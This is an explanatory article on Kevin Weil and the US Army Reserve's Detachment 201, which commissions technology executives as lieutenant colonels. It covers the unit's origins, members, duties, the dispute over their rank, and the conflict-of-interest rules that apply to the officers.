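# Kevin Weil and Detachment 201, the US Army Reserve's unit for technology executives

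## What is Detachment 201, and how did Kevin Weil come to join it?

On June 13, 2025, the day before the US Army's 250th birthday, four technology executives were sworn in as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, the Army's part-time force. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab. The four made up a new unit, Detachment 201, which the Army also calls the Executive Innovation Corps. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes it as a way for senior technology executives to serve in uniform as part-time advisers while keeping their civilian careers.

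The ceremony took place at Joint Base Myer-Henderson Hall in Arlington, Virginia. A photograph in the U.S. Army Reserve's *Army Reserve Soldiers front and center of Army's new Detachment 201* (2025) shows Sankar and Weil reciting the oath. All four wore combat gear and boots, according to OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley Enlists in the Business of War*. The article also quotes Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll on why the Army wanted them: "We desperately need what they are good at."

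The number in the unit's name refers to one of the three-digit status codes that web servers send in response to requests. Code 404 means the server could not find the page, and 201 means it has created something new. Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels* reports that Bosworth explained the reference in a post on X.

### Reservists, direct commissions and the rank of lieutenant colonel

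Most members of the Army Reserve hold civilian jobs and serve a limited number of days each year. The Reserve is a purely federal force, unlike the National Guard, which state governors can call up.

A commission is the formal appointment that makes someone an officer. Most Army officers earn theirs through the military academy at West Point, a university training program or the Army's own officer school, and start as second lieutenants, the lowest officer rank. In a direct commission, the Army instead appoints a civilian as an officer because the person already has a skill that it needs and that would take years to teach. Doctors, lawyers and veterinarians commonly enter the Reserve this way, as do some specialists from industry, in logistics for example.

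The executives joined as lieutenant colonels, an unusually high rank for a direct commission. Task & Purpose notes that most officers with direct commissions begin as captains or majors, ranks at which they can practice their profession without being expected to lead troops. Lieutenant colonel sits between major and colonel. Baker (2026) writes in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* that most officers need more than a decade to reach it, while Task & Purpose puts it well into the second decade of a career. A lieutenant colonel typically commands a battalion of 300 to 1,000 soldiers. The executives were never likely to command one, so their rank reflects seniority in business and doesn't carry the usual duties.

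### From a personnel plan to an Army unit

The idea for Detachment 201 began on the personnel side of the Pentagon. In April 2023 the Pentagon appointed Brynt Parmeter as its first chief talent management officer. He had been an Army officer and then a personnel executive at Walmart, according to DefenseScoop's *Brynt Parmeter, former Walmart exec, tapped to be DOD's first-ever Chief Talent*. His new job was to shape how the whole department finds and keeps people. Shinego reports in *DOD talent chief aims to reform hiring to attract Gen Z* that Parmeter worried that much of the Pentagon's civilian workforce was nearing retirement and too few people in their twenties were joining.

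TechRadar's *US government wants to recruit tech leaders to help boost security*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a proposal to bring leading figures from Silicon Valley into the reserves as part-time officers. Parmeter expected them to help with national-security problems "in the decades to come". The Best of AI summary *Silicon Valley tech execs are joining the US Army Reserve* (2025) dates the Pentagon's call to October 2024 and adds that the recruits would hold high-ranking positions and work on short projects in data and cybersecurity. The Pentagon had therefore made the idea public under Joe Biden, before the election that returned Donald Trump to office, and the Trump administration carried it out.

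Parmeter's office served all the armed services, but the unit that appeared eight months later belonged to the Army, which has since called the first four officers its "pilot cohort". The Army had its own reasons to be interested. It had just announced the Army Transformation Initiative, a program of restructuring and modernization, and its leaders wanted to buy more from start-ups and less from the large traditional contractors known as primes. Driscoll said in May 2025 that it would be a success if one of the primes went out of business within two years, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'*.

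The Army's announcement lists the four executives' names and employers but does not explain how they were selected. *US Army recruits tech execs* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that the Army released a form for interested executives only after these four had joined, so they could not have applied through it. Their careers had already crossed. McGrew had worked at Palantir, where Sankar was the thirteenth employee. Weil joined OpenAI in 2024, a few months before McGrew left, and had earlier worked at the company that is now Meta, where Bosworth has been since 2006. The first cohort therefore came from a small, connected part of the industry, though this is not improper in a pilot with four places.

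### What the Army said the unit was for

According to the U.S. Army announcement, the unit's purpose is broad. The officers are to work on selected projects and steer the Army toward technology it can field quickly and in large numbers, in support of the Army Transformation Initiative. On the day of the ceremony, Col. Dave Butler, spokesman for the Army's chief of staff, put more emphasis on "broader conceptual things like talent management" in comments to Breaking Defense. He meant how to bring technically minded people into the military and how to train them afterwards, which is close to Parmeter's original concern. Task & Purpose describes a program to help the Army adopt commercial technology such as drones and robots on a large scale.

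These aims can coexist, but they call for different people. An executive who has hired thousands of engineers can advise on recruiting without knowing anything about drones. According to the announcement, the swearing-in was also meant to inspire other technology professionals to serve, and by that measure the four were useful to the Army just by appearing in uniform, apart from any advice they gave.

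Butler defended the arrangement by telling Breaking Defense that the Army had done this "over and over" when the country needed top talent. It used to do so in wartime, he said, and was now doing it beforehand, to prepare and to deter. *Tech execs enlist in Army Reserve for new innovation detachment* (Military Times, 2025) supports only part of that argument. It cites the scientists of the Second World War and, more recently, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology. Both show that the military has long relied on outside experts, but the article presents them as examples of civilian expertise and treats putting current executives in uniform as new.

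### Weil's road to the unit

The U.S. Army Reserve credits Weil with expertise in artificial intelligence, "scaling tech platforms", satellites, and geospatial technologies (tools for collecting and using data about places on Earth). These areas match his career fairly closely.

Weil studied physics and mathematics at Harvard, graduating in 2005, and took a master's degree in physics at Stanford. At Twitter, now X, he rose to head of product and, by his own account, helped the company grow from 40 employees to 4,000 and from no revenue to $2 billion a year. He then became vice-president of product at Instagram. Desmarais credits him with launching Instagram Stories, the feature for sharing pictures and videos of the day. Before going to OpenAI, Weil held a senior post at Planet Labs, a company that photographs the Earth from satellites.

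From 2024, Weil's job at OpenAI was to turn the company's research into products for consumers, developers and businesses. In *Open AI Insider on GPT-5, AGI & the Great AI Race* (Diamandis, 2025), an interview published two months after the swearing-in, Weil said OpenAI would rather release a model early and often than hold it back until it is fully developed, because the company learns from how people use it. This approach may appeal to an army that says it adopts technology too slowly, though a weapons program is very different from a chatbot, which Weil said had 700 million users.

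Sankar and Bosworth, who joined alongside Weil, both gave patriotic reasons for accepting their commissions. In an article published on the day of the ceremony, Sankar wrote that his father grew up in a mud hut in India and that technologists now needed to repay a debt to America. Bosworth posted that he had accepted "in a personal capacity" because he wanted to help advance American technology.

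Neither explanation would have been well received in Silicon Valley some years earlier, when software contracts with the Pentagon set off protests among technology workers. "The tides have turned," Bosworth told a conference in San Francisco that June, adding that the Valley was more patriotic than people gave it credit for. San Jose Inside's *The Militarization of Silicon Valley* attributes the change to the political climate, competition with China, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, in which drones and AI-backed weapons became crucial. Commercial interest is another reason, since Palantir and OpenAI were already Pentagon contractors and Meta had just announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril.

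### Weil after OpenAI

Weil is no longer at OpenAI. Diamandis still introduced him as chief product officer in August 2025. Weil later moved to running OpenAI for Science, the company's project to speed up scientific research with AI. On April 17, 2026, he announced that he was leaving, on the same day as the head of OpenAI's video team (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company*, 2026). *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) gives Weil's last title as vice president of OpenAI for Science and counts his exit as one of a long series that year.

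Some later coverage wrongly describes Weil as still working at OpenAI. In July 2026 he joined the board of Stoke Space, a company near Seattle that is developing a fully reusable rocket and that he had advised since its early days. *OpenAI's Kevin Weil joins Stoke Space board as rocket startup grows* (Mullick, 2026) calls him a former OpenAI executive in its first sentence, but then says he "currently serves as chief product officer at OpenAI". Weil had left the company almost three months earlier, and had given up the product job before that. The page for his June talk, *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (Weil, 2026), already lists both his OpenAI posts as previous ones.

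Weil now works mainly on his own company, Warp Sciences, which he launched on October 22, 2026 with $215 million from investors at a valuation of $865 million, according to *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Warp is building an automated laboratory in the United States for a laborious step in drug development, in which chemists make hundreds or thousands of variants of a promising molecule. Drug companies have long sent that work to China, especially to WuXi AppTec. In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi to its list of companies linked to China's military, but a judge blocked the listing in August. If Weil ever had to deal with that dispute in his Army role, the unit's rules would require him to recuse himself because of his financial interest in it.

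Weil was very probably still a member of the detachment in the middle of 2026. In June, two months after he left OpenAI, Baker described the newest officers as joining the four from the year before, Weil among them. Leaving OpenAI would not in itself have ended his commission, because the Army appointed individuals, whatever their employers hoped to gain, and McGrew had already left the company when he took the same oath. There is little evidence about Weil's status in the months since.

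### The second cohort

Driscoll swore in those newest officers on June 10, 2026, again at Joint Base Myer-Henderson Hall. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) names three: Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects a large share of web traffic; Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research laboratory and was later a vice president at Reddit. They brought the number of officers who had joined the unit to seven.

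| Officer | Cohort | Position when commissioned |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | First (June 2025) | Chief technology officer, Palantir |
| Andrew Bosworth | First (June 2025) | Chief technology officer, Meta |
| Kevin Weil | First (June 2025) | Chief product officer, OpenAI (left the company in April 2026) |
| Bob McGrew | First (June 2025) | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; former chief research officer, OpenAI |
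| Dane Knecht | Second (June 2026) | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare |
| Sam Pullara | Second (June 2026) | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures |
| Serkan Piantino | Second (June 2026) | Co-founder, Facebook AI Research; former vice president of products, Reddit |

The second cohort changed the unit's character somewhat. None of its three members came from a company that mainly builds advanced AI models, and after Weil left OpenAI, nobody on the list still worked there. Bosworth, who oversaw Meta's AI work, headsets and smart glasses in 2025, was the clearest remaining example of a current executive at a large AI developer.

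The Army has also changed how people join, and now speaks of selecting "applicants" at executive level. It says that a reformed application process, which covers its direct commissions in general, has cut the time to bring in an officer from more than 18 months to about six. The Navy has since taken up the approach. Harper (2026), in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*, reports that in November 2026 Ben Kohlmann, the Navy's assistant secretary for manpower and Reserve affairs, promoted a new innovation unit that is to use direct commissions to bring sought-after technology experts into the Navy Reserve.

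## What do the officers do, and do they need a uniform to do it?

The officers of Detachment 201 owe the Army a few weeks of work a year, though Army officials have given different figures. In June 2025 Steve Warren, an Army spokesman, said the executives would serve one weekend a month and two full weeks a year like any other reservist, according to Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually do* (2025). That schedule comes to about 38 days. The technology journalist Steven Levy, in WIRED's *What Big Tech's Band of Execs Will Do in the Army* (2025), put the commitment at about 120 hours a year, or fifteen eight-hour days. The officers could work some of those hours remotely, which Levy noted other reservists cannot do. By June 2026 the Army was giving a minimum of 112 hours, or fourteen eight-hour days, which covers the two full weeks but not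 the monthly weekends.

Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that the second cohort signed up for eight years. They joined the Army's cyber branch as Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists whom the Army assigns individually to support an active organization and who don't train with a regular reserve unit. An officer working only the minimum would serve 896 hours over the eight years, a little over five months of full-time work. The Army gave these terms for the three newest officers, and Weil's contract may differ.

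*Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves from DoD Business Dealings* (2025), an article by the news site Military.com, estimates that a new part-time lieutenant colonel earns roughly $10,000 a year, depending on the hours worked. Sankar, who sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024, pledged to give his Army pay to a charity for soldiers and their families.

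### Training and deployment

The Army's account of the training changed several times in the summer of 2025. Before the swearing-in, officials indicated to Task & Purpose that the four would attend the six-week Direct Commission Course at Fort Benning, Georgia, and take the Army's fitness test. Three days after the ceremony, the outlet published a correction saying they would do neither. Instead, they would get up to two weeks of instruction, partly online, in fitness, marksmanship and basics such as military customs and how to wear the uniform. The Army then reversed its position on the fitness test. Its spokesman Maj. Matthew Visser said in July that the executives would take the same tests as any other reserve officer, Mayes-Osterman (2025) reported in *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield*.

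The rules for the second cohort are stricter, at least on paper. Lt. Col. Orlandon Howard, an Army spokesman, told Task & Purpose that the new officers must meet every requirement of the Direct Commission Course. They have to pass annual fitness tests, qualify with weapons, and train in medical care and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. They take the course partly online and partly at Fort Benning, where other new officers spend the full six weeks.

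Officials have also differed on whether the officers could go to war. In 2025 the Army told Levy that it would not send the four into battle. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) quotes a January 2026 interview in which Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called the officers "deployable assets" and praised their willingness to "get shot at". Both statements could be accurate, since a reservist can be eligible for deployment while the Army has no plan to deploy him. But Miller cited the danger as a reason to respect the officers, and it is a weak reason if the 2025 assurance still holds.

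### The work so far

When the Army commissioned the first cohort, it promised "targeted projects" in its announcement but named none. Warren told reporters that the officers would learn the fundamentals before getting their projects. Butler, the spokesman for the Army's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the work would probably not involve big purchases or "programs of record", the Pentagon's term for established programs with their own funding. Parmeter, the Pentagon talent chief behind the idea, gave Levy a hypothetical example. The commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, planning for threats over the next five to ten years, might ask the detachment how advances in AI would affect security there.

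The first concrete assignment was recruitment and talent, which had little to do with AI. Sankar told Mayes-Osterman in July 2025 that he would work on this subject because lawyers had to clear his tasks and it was "a safe space". Visser said the other three would work on subjects including "autonomy", "human performance" and the organic industrial base, the Army's own network of depots, arsenals and ammunition plants. He did not say who would take which.

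A year later, the Army said in its announcement of the second cohort that the first four officers had given "strategic counsel" and that their work had "influenced" the analysis of data on munitions supply chains, investments in the organic industrial base, early strategies for autonomous systems, and counter-drone technology. These are real problems for the Army. Baker points out that the war in Iran had strained US stocks of munitions and raised doubts about whether the Pentagon could sustain a major conflict.

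Miller had been more specific in the January interview with DefenseScoop. He said the Army had let the executives embed with units, in uniform, to see what was going on and help work out what to do next. He said they had helped develop a scheme for placing software developers with operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, which the Army uses to try out new technology. They had also helped identify critical supply chains for munitions, to shorten manufacturing times, and had worked on applying methods from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots. Sankar, he said, had been "very helpful" on talent management.

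All of these claims come from the Army. When DefenseScoop asked for more about the unit's work, a spokesperson repeated the list from the announcement. "Influenced" could mean anything from designing a program to making one useful remark in a meeting. Some coverage has claimed more than the Army did. Task & Purpose credits the first cohort with helping to build data-analysis tools for munitions supply chains, while the Army's announcement says only that the officers influenced the analysis. Howard gave Baker perhaps the best description of an ordinary working day. He said the officers join "collaborative advisory and brainstorming sessions" with senior leaders and advise Army teams directly on technical changes to their systems, but Baker still found their daily duties unclear.

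No public source attributes a specific task to Weil. The U.S. Army Reserve photo caption lists his expertise but no assignment. He probably worked on one or more of the subjects that Visser gave for the three officers other than Sankar, but this is an inference, and Visser left his list open-ended. The second cohort had no projects in June 2026 because the Army was still reviewing the new officers' financial disclosures.

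### The case for a uniform

Civilians advise and brainstorm for the Pentagon all the time. Levy said the job sounded like consulting and asked whether the four could have given the same help from the private sector. Weil answered, in June 2025, that soldiers would take the advice more seriously from an officer. "There's nothing wrong with being a contractor," he said, but on an exercise it makes a difference that "we're wearing the same uniform, having taken the same oath."

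Miller gave DefenseScoop much the same answer half a year later. He said units notice when someone who comes to work on their problems is "wearing the cloth of our nation", and stressed that he was saying this as a senior civilian. He also said that the executives had wanted to serve in uniform, and that the law on direct commissions let the Army recognize their education and experience with a higher rank. Warren's reason had more to do with the executives than the soldiers. He told Mayes-Osterman, "We want them invested."

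Levy countered that the Pentagon could already get such help in other ways. The Defense Digital Service took technology workers full time for up to two years. Parmeter conceded that a trusted-adviser program also let civilians work on projects part time or full time, and called it useful, but said "we wanted to go beyond that". Mayes-Osterman adds that outside advisers are common enough in the Pentagon to have their own job title, "highly qualified experts". There was also a uniformed option before the detachment, the Army Reserve's 75th Innovation Command, which Wikipedia's *Detachment 201* describes as having similar functions.

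How much the uniform adds probably depends on where the officer is working. A lieutenant colonel who visits a battalion holds the same rank as its commander, so Weil and Miller's argument is plausible there. In the Pentagon that rank is fairly junior, and Military.com describes it as often the bare minimum for getting into the room. Of the reported tasks, the plan to place software developers with operational units best fits the argument, because soldiers in the field had to accept it. Headquarters handles munitions supply chains and investment in arsenals, and a civilian with the right contacts and a security clearance could presumably have done as much there. Neither Weil nor Miller gave an example of soldiers following advice because it came from an officer, and Weil was speaking within days of the ceremony, before he had advised anyone.

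### Wartime precedents

Butler and Parmeter defended the commissions with examples from both world wars. The Army commissioned a top railway executive in 1917, William Knudsen of General Motors in 1942 and the head of a gas and electric company in 1944. Knudsen became a lieutenant general, four ranks above the lieutenant colonel rank given to Weil and the others, which was modest by comparison.

None of the precedents shows the arrangement that makes Detachment 201 unusual, in which an executive serves two or three weeks a year in peacetime while running technology at a company that sells to the Pentagon. As Levy pointed out, those men held full-time posts during world wars. Parmeter told Levy that he had wanted "an Oppenheimer-like situation", in which senior people could serve immediately and keep their jobs. The comparison is odd because Robert Oppenheimer was a civilian and worked full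 time leading the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

Parmeter drew a closer parallel with the many reservists who already work in the technology industry, including, he said, some generals at Google. But Levy presumed that none of them had started out as a senior officer or had permission to do part of their service from home.

### The dispute over rank

The Army commissioned the executives as lieutenant colonels. The law allows direct commissions one rank higher, up to colonel, but those would have needed the Senate's approval, as Military.com notes.

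Some veterans objected. Tom Arnhold, a retired lawyer who served 24 years in the Kansas Army National Guard, would cap direct commissions at captain, two ranks below lieutenant colonel. In *The Army just turned 4 Big Tech execs*, Arnhold (2025) asks what would happen in an emergency if the senior officer present had no military training, and whether the executives know how to fire and clean a weapon. He argues that the Army can pay bonuses for rare skills it needs. At a minimum, he wants such officers to pass the fitness test, complete the Direct Commission Course and then take the further courses other officers need for promotion.

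The emergency he describes is unlikely, since the executives don't command troops. The fitness tests and weapons qualification required of the second cohort also partly answer his criticism. His point about the later courses still stands, because the Army's published terms don't require the executives to catch up on the years of professional schooling that the rank normally implies. Weil seemed aware of the problem. "I'm still a little bit sensitive to the title," he told Levy, explaining that others had given their lives or careers to the service and that he wanted to earn the title.

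The usual defense of the executives' rank is that the military also gives doctors, chaplains and veterinarians a head start. Baker makes this comparison but notes that those professionals start only slightly higher than other new officers and go through their own version of boot camp. They also join to do a defined job, such as surgery, whereas the Army commissioned the four executives before looking for suitable projects.

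That order of events gives some support to Shannon French, a professor of ethics at Case Western Reserve University who taught military ethics at the US Naval Academy for 11 years. French told Mayes-Osterman that "tremendous AI hype" from the executives' own companies had driven the change more than the military's needs had. But Visser told Defense One that the defense secretary's office had proposed the idea to the armed services about 18 months earlier, and that the Army volunteered to try it. Sankar, though, says he first proposed joining at around the same time, so it is hard to separate what the Pentagon wanted from what the industry was offering.

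Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supports bringing outside experts into the military for reasons that don't depend on AI. She told Military.com that a war in the Indo-Pacific would force the military to call on more of them, and that she would look beyond Silicon Valley to delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx, which know how to move supplies. "Tech is the hot new thing, but think about the logistics piece," she said. Her argument is a good one for the general idea, but it fits the detachment's membership less well, because none of the seven officers in its first two cohorts came from a logistics company.

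Opinion inside the government was similar. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen people, mostly Army and Pentagon officials along with analysts and congressional aides, and found strong support for bringing top technologists into uniform. Nearly all the people interviewed also thought the Army had handled the launch badly.

### Faster entry, and a Navy unit

The Army has since opened uniformed service to more people with technical skills. In June 2025 Visser said the detachment was open to people without senior posts in industry, but by 2026 the Army had separated them from the executives. Detachment 201 now takes executives with at least ten years' experience and a record of growing organizations, while people with three to five years in technology jobs can join elsewhere in the Army as lieutenants or captains, according to Task & Purpose. The second group serves in operational units or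 on command staffs, in fields such as AI, robotics and networks. Their route is close to what Arnhold asked for, and the Army's shorter application process covers it too.

The Navy's version, the Navy Innovation Unit, starts with 15 existing reservists who work at leading Silicon Valley organizations and pairs them with ten founders and chief executives from outside the service. Harper reports that Kohlmann, the Navy official in charge of manpower and Reserve affairs, described the unit this way in November 2026. The outside recruits enter as lieutenant commanders or commanders, the Navy's equivalents of major and lieutenant colonel, so some will start a rank lower than Weil did.

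The Navy also advertised the places on social media. It said it would judge candidates on their open-source software, patent applications and published research, and received about 300 applications for the ten places. The Army had filled its first four places without an open call. Kohlmann said the Navy can't match private-sector pay and has to attract people with the importance of the work. He promised the recruits a chance to "go run wild within our systems and help us get better".

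## Can the officers advise the Army without a conflict of interest?

The officers can advise without a conflict on subjects that don't affect their companies or their own investments, but that rules out much of what an AI executive knows best. When the first cohort took the oath in June 2025, three of the four still worked for companies that sold to the Pentagon or were trying to. Mayes-Osterman put the value of the companies' military contracts at more than a billion dollars. Only Thinking Machines Lab, which McGrew advised, had no Army contracts.

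### The money at stake

Palantir had the most business with the Army. Mayes-Osterman reports that the Army awarded it a $795 million contract in May 2025. Military.com mentions a $759 million Army contract for AI development, which is probably the same one with two digits swapped. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* (2026) cites another contract, worth $823 million, for intelligence analytics, and adds that Palantir has since become the Pentagon's main AI platform. Sankar reportedly still held Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million in June 2026, even after large stock sales in 2024.

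OpenAI announced a $200 million contract to develop AI for the Pentagon within days of the ceremony. Contracts of that size take longer than a few days to negotiate, so it is very unlikely that Weil won it through advice he gave as an officer. But he joined the Army just as his employer was becoming a significant military supplier. OpenAI's Pentagon business has grown since then. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to use technology from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others on its classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Weil had announced two weeks earlier that he was leaving OpenAI.

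Meta's interest was mostly in future sales. Shortly before Bosworth took the oath, the company announced a partnership with Anduril to pursue military contracts in AI and augmented reality, which Military.com said could be worth millions of dollars.

Less is known about the second cohort. The Next Web says the employers of all seven officers have "active or potential" defense contracts, but gives no sums for Cloudflare or Sutter Hill Ventures. Pullara's position may be the hardest to judge from outside, because an investment firm can hold stakes in many start-ups, any of which might want to sell to the Army. The Army identified Piantino only by his past posts, so his current interests are unclear.

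### What the law forbids

The main rule is section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), which Congress passed in 1962. It bars federal officials from taking part "personally and substantially", in their official role, in a contract or other "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of their spouses, minor children and employers count as their own, as do those of any organization that they serve as directors or are negotiating to join.

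Under section 208, taking part includes giving advice, so an officer who only recommends his own company's product can break the law. In June 2025, when reporters asked about oversight of the unit, the Army spokesman Steve Warren replied that the officers were "not making acquisition decisions", according to Defense One. Even if that is true, they could still break the law by giving advice.

The rule covers only a "particular matter", which is one that focuses on specific parties or on an identifiable group of them, such as the companies in one industry. It doesn't cover very broad policy, such as whether the Army should train more programmers. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024) gives the example of an adviser who works for the manufacturer of a weapon and so may not join a discussion of whether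 the Pentagon should continue the weapons program.

These laws are hard to apply to reservists, who are officials only some of the time. Under the U.S. Code's *5 USC 2105*, a reservist who isn't on active duty does not count as a federal employee just because he belongs to the reserves. But the U.S. Code's *§ 202. Definitions* classifies a reserve officer as a "special Government employee" while he is on active duty solely for training. This category is for temporary government workers who serve no more than 130 days a year, and section 208 applies to them too. If a reserve officer volunteers for more than 130 days of extended active duty, these laws treat him as a regular officer. The Office of Government Ethics describes a case in which an appeals court held a reservist to that limit. The officers of Detachment 201 are well below the 130-day limit, since they owe the Army 14 to 38 days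 a year, depending on which of the Army's figures is right.

These definitions are less clear about an officer who advises a general from home on a day when he isn't on active duty. But the Joint Ethics Regulation, the Pentagon's code of conduct, applies to reservists whenever they perform official duties. Howard, the Army spokesman, cited it in June 2026 as the basis of the unit's rules.

Howard also listed the Army's safeguards. Each officer takes annual ethics training and files OGE Form 450, a disclosure of financial interests, and lawyers review every task before the officer accepts it. Mayes-Osterman reports that military lawyers can order reservists to sell investments that might affect their service. Form 450 is confidential, so rival companies and journalists can't see what an officer owns or check whether the lawyers made the right decisions.

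The official who appointed an officer can also waive section 208 in writing, if the officer's interest is too small to be likely to affect his work. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office says the Pentagon rarely grants waivers. Outsiders can request a copy of a waiver, but not of the confidential disclosure form. The Pentagon may withhold any information in the waiver that the Freedom of Information Act exempts.

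### A hypothetical case: Weil and AI for logistics

Suppose the Army wants software that predicts which spare parts its units will need, OpenAI and other companies bid to supply it, and a general asks Weil which bid is best. There is no public record of such a request.

If the general had asked in late 2025, when Weil still worked at OpenAI, Weil would have had to recuse himself. OpenAI stood to gain from the contract, and its interest counted as his even if he owned no shares. A question such as how AI might improve Army logistics over the next decade might have been too broad for section 208 to apply, but the Army's lawyers could still have told him not to answer it.

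Suppose Weil has left OpenAI but kept shares in it when the general asks. (Whether he has kept any is not public.) OpenAI's interest would no longer count as his, but the shares would give him an interest of his own. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office mentions a limited exemption for stock worth up to $15,000, but a former senior executive's stake would probably be worth far more. Weil would have to recuse himself, sell the shares or get a waiver.

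If Weil has left OpenAI and kept no shares, section 208 no longer bars him from working on its bid, but a newer rule does. A defense law for 2022 requires Pentagon personnel to stay out of contracts and similar matters involving a former employer for two years after leaving it. For Weil, that period runs until about April 2028. The rule applies only where OpenAI is a party, so he could still help the Army decide what the software should do before any company had bid. This gap matters because a buyer's requirements can favor one supplier.

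Weil now runs Warp Sciences and sits on the board of Stoke Space, so he would also have to stay out of matters that affect either company's finances. Spare-parts software probably wouldn't affect them.

### Did the rules on recusal change?

Two weeks after the first ceremony, Military.com reported that the four executives "will not recuse themselves from business dealings" with the Pentagon. A year later, Howard told DefenseScoop that recusal from "any matter affecting the financial interests" of the unit's members was mandatory. It seems that either the Army had tightened the rules or one of the accounts was wrong.

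More likely, they were about different things. Section 208 applies only to what people do "as a Government officer or employee". It stops Sankar from advising the Army on Palantir's software as a lieutenant colonel, but not from selling the Army that software a week later as Palantir's chief technology officer, because he is then acting for the company. Military.com didn't define "business dealings", but the phrase fits this kind of company business, while Howard was talking about Army tasks. DefenseScoop added to the confusion by summarizing Howard's answer as "mandatory recusal from business dealings".

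Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, had made the same distinction in his January 2026 interview with DefenseScoop. "We put very tight guardrails on them," he said. Sankar, for example, could not deal with any AI program "in his reserve capacity", but had helped with talent management, according to Miller. Miller did not mention any limit on Sankar's work for Palantir.

There is little sign that the rules changed between the two accounts. Section 208 was already more than 60 years old. In June 2025 Warren said the four were under the same conflict-of-interest policies as other reservists, and a month later Sankar told Mayes-Osterman that lawyers decided what he could work on. The officers had to declare potential conflicts from the start. But the Army explained itself much better in 2026. The annual training and the review of every task may have been new, or the Army may not have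 mentioned them before.

The law bars a special Government employee from representing a company to the government on a specific contract or dispute that he worked on as an official, according to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office. Once he has served more than 60 days at the Pentagon in the previous year, the ban covers every specific contract or dispute pending there. The unit's officers serve 38 days a year or less, so they would not normally reach that threshold. Under these laws, Sankar can lead a Palantir sales pitch to the Army if he hasn't worked on the same contract in uniform.

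### Contracts, inside knowledge and favoritism

Critics worry that an officer might steer contracts to his own company or bring it inside knowledge and contacts, and that the Army might appear to favor his employer. Recusal mainly addresses the first worry, because an officer who stays out of everything that affects his company's finances has little chance to steer contracts to it. Howard told DefenseScoop that the unit's officers are "legally barred from the vendor selection process".

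Early advice on strategy is harder to police. The Army credits the first cohort with influencing its counter-drone work but hasn't said which officers did that work. OpenAI partnered with Anduril in 2024 to combine its AI with Anduril's data on drone threats (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Meta also had a partnership with Anduril. If Weil or Bosworth worked on counter-drone strategy, the lawyers should have asked whether his employer stood to gain. McGrew may have been a safer choice, though he too might have had investments to declare.

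Strict recusal also makes the officers less useful. The Army recruited Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, one of its main AI suppliers, but had to keep him away from AI work. His work on recruitment may well be valuable, but many people without a stake in Palantir could have done it.

Recusal does less to address what the officers learn. Someone who embeds with a unit or sits in on brainstorming sessions with generals finds out what the Army lacks and who makes the decisions. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office warns special Government employees not to disclose nonpublic information, trade on it or use their official titles to promote a business. But an executive can't forget what he has learned about the Army's problems when he next plans a product, and none of these rules stops him from staying in touch with the people he has met.

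Military.com expected the commissions to give the executives more chances to network in the Pentagon and regular contact with senior Army leaders, but acknowledged that an executive of a large company probably has more influence than a reserve officer without a notable title. A national security adviser in Congress told the site that they worry "when it isn't obvious what rich guys get out of something".

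The appearance of favoritism is the hardest problem to solve, because an officer can cause it without doing anything. A procurement official might favor Palantir because its technology chief, Sankar, is a fellow officer, even if Sankar never mentions the contract. When DefenseScoop asked whether the Army considers the executives' service when it awards contracts, Howard answered that the officers take no part in choosing vendors. His answer is reassuring about the officers' own conduct, but it doesn't address whether their service influences the officials who do choose.

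Dru Brenner-Beck, a retired Army lawyer who was deputy general counsel for the Army's inspector general, told Mayes-Osterman that the executives had "blatant conflicts of interest" and that their companies' competitors had reason to ask questions. Sankar's role in recruiting the first officers adds to the concern, since he said he had personally recruited the other three. The Army replied that the four men's corporate ties were no more of a problem than those of other reservists, some of whom work for defense contractors. That reply is fair as a point of law, but few reservists run a contractor's technology or own hundreds of millions of dollars of its shares.

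Most of the officials whom Military.com interviewed saw long-term promise in the unit for the Army, but several warned that any future Pentagon deal with the executives' companies could look tainted, which might sour the Army's relations with competing contractors. Military.com concluded that there was "virtually no systemic oversight" of the potential conflicts. This was too strong if it meant that no rules applied, but at that point the Army had given the public little reason to think otherwise.

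### The request for an investigation

On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's Inspector General to investigate the appointments. According to the news site MeriTalk, the group's letter compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". The group argued that all four executives had a financial interest in the Pentagon's use of AI and might break federal law by using their positions or nonpublic information to help their outside employers.

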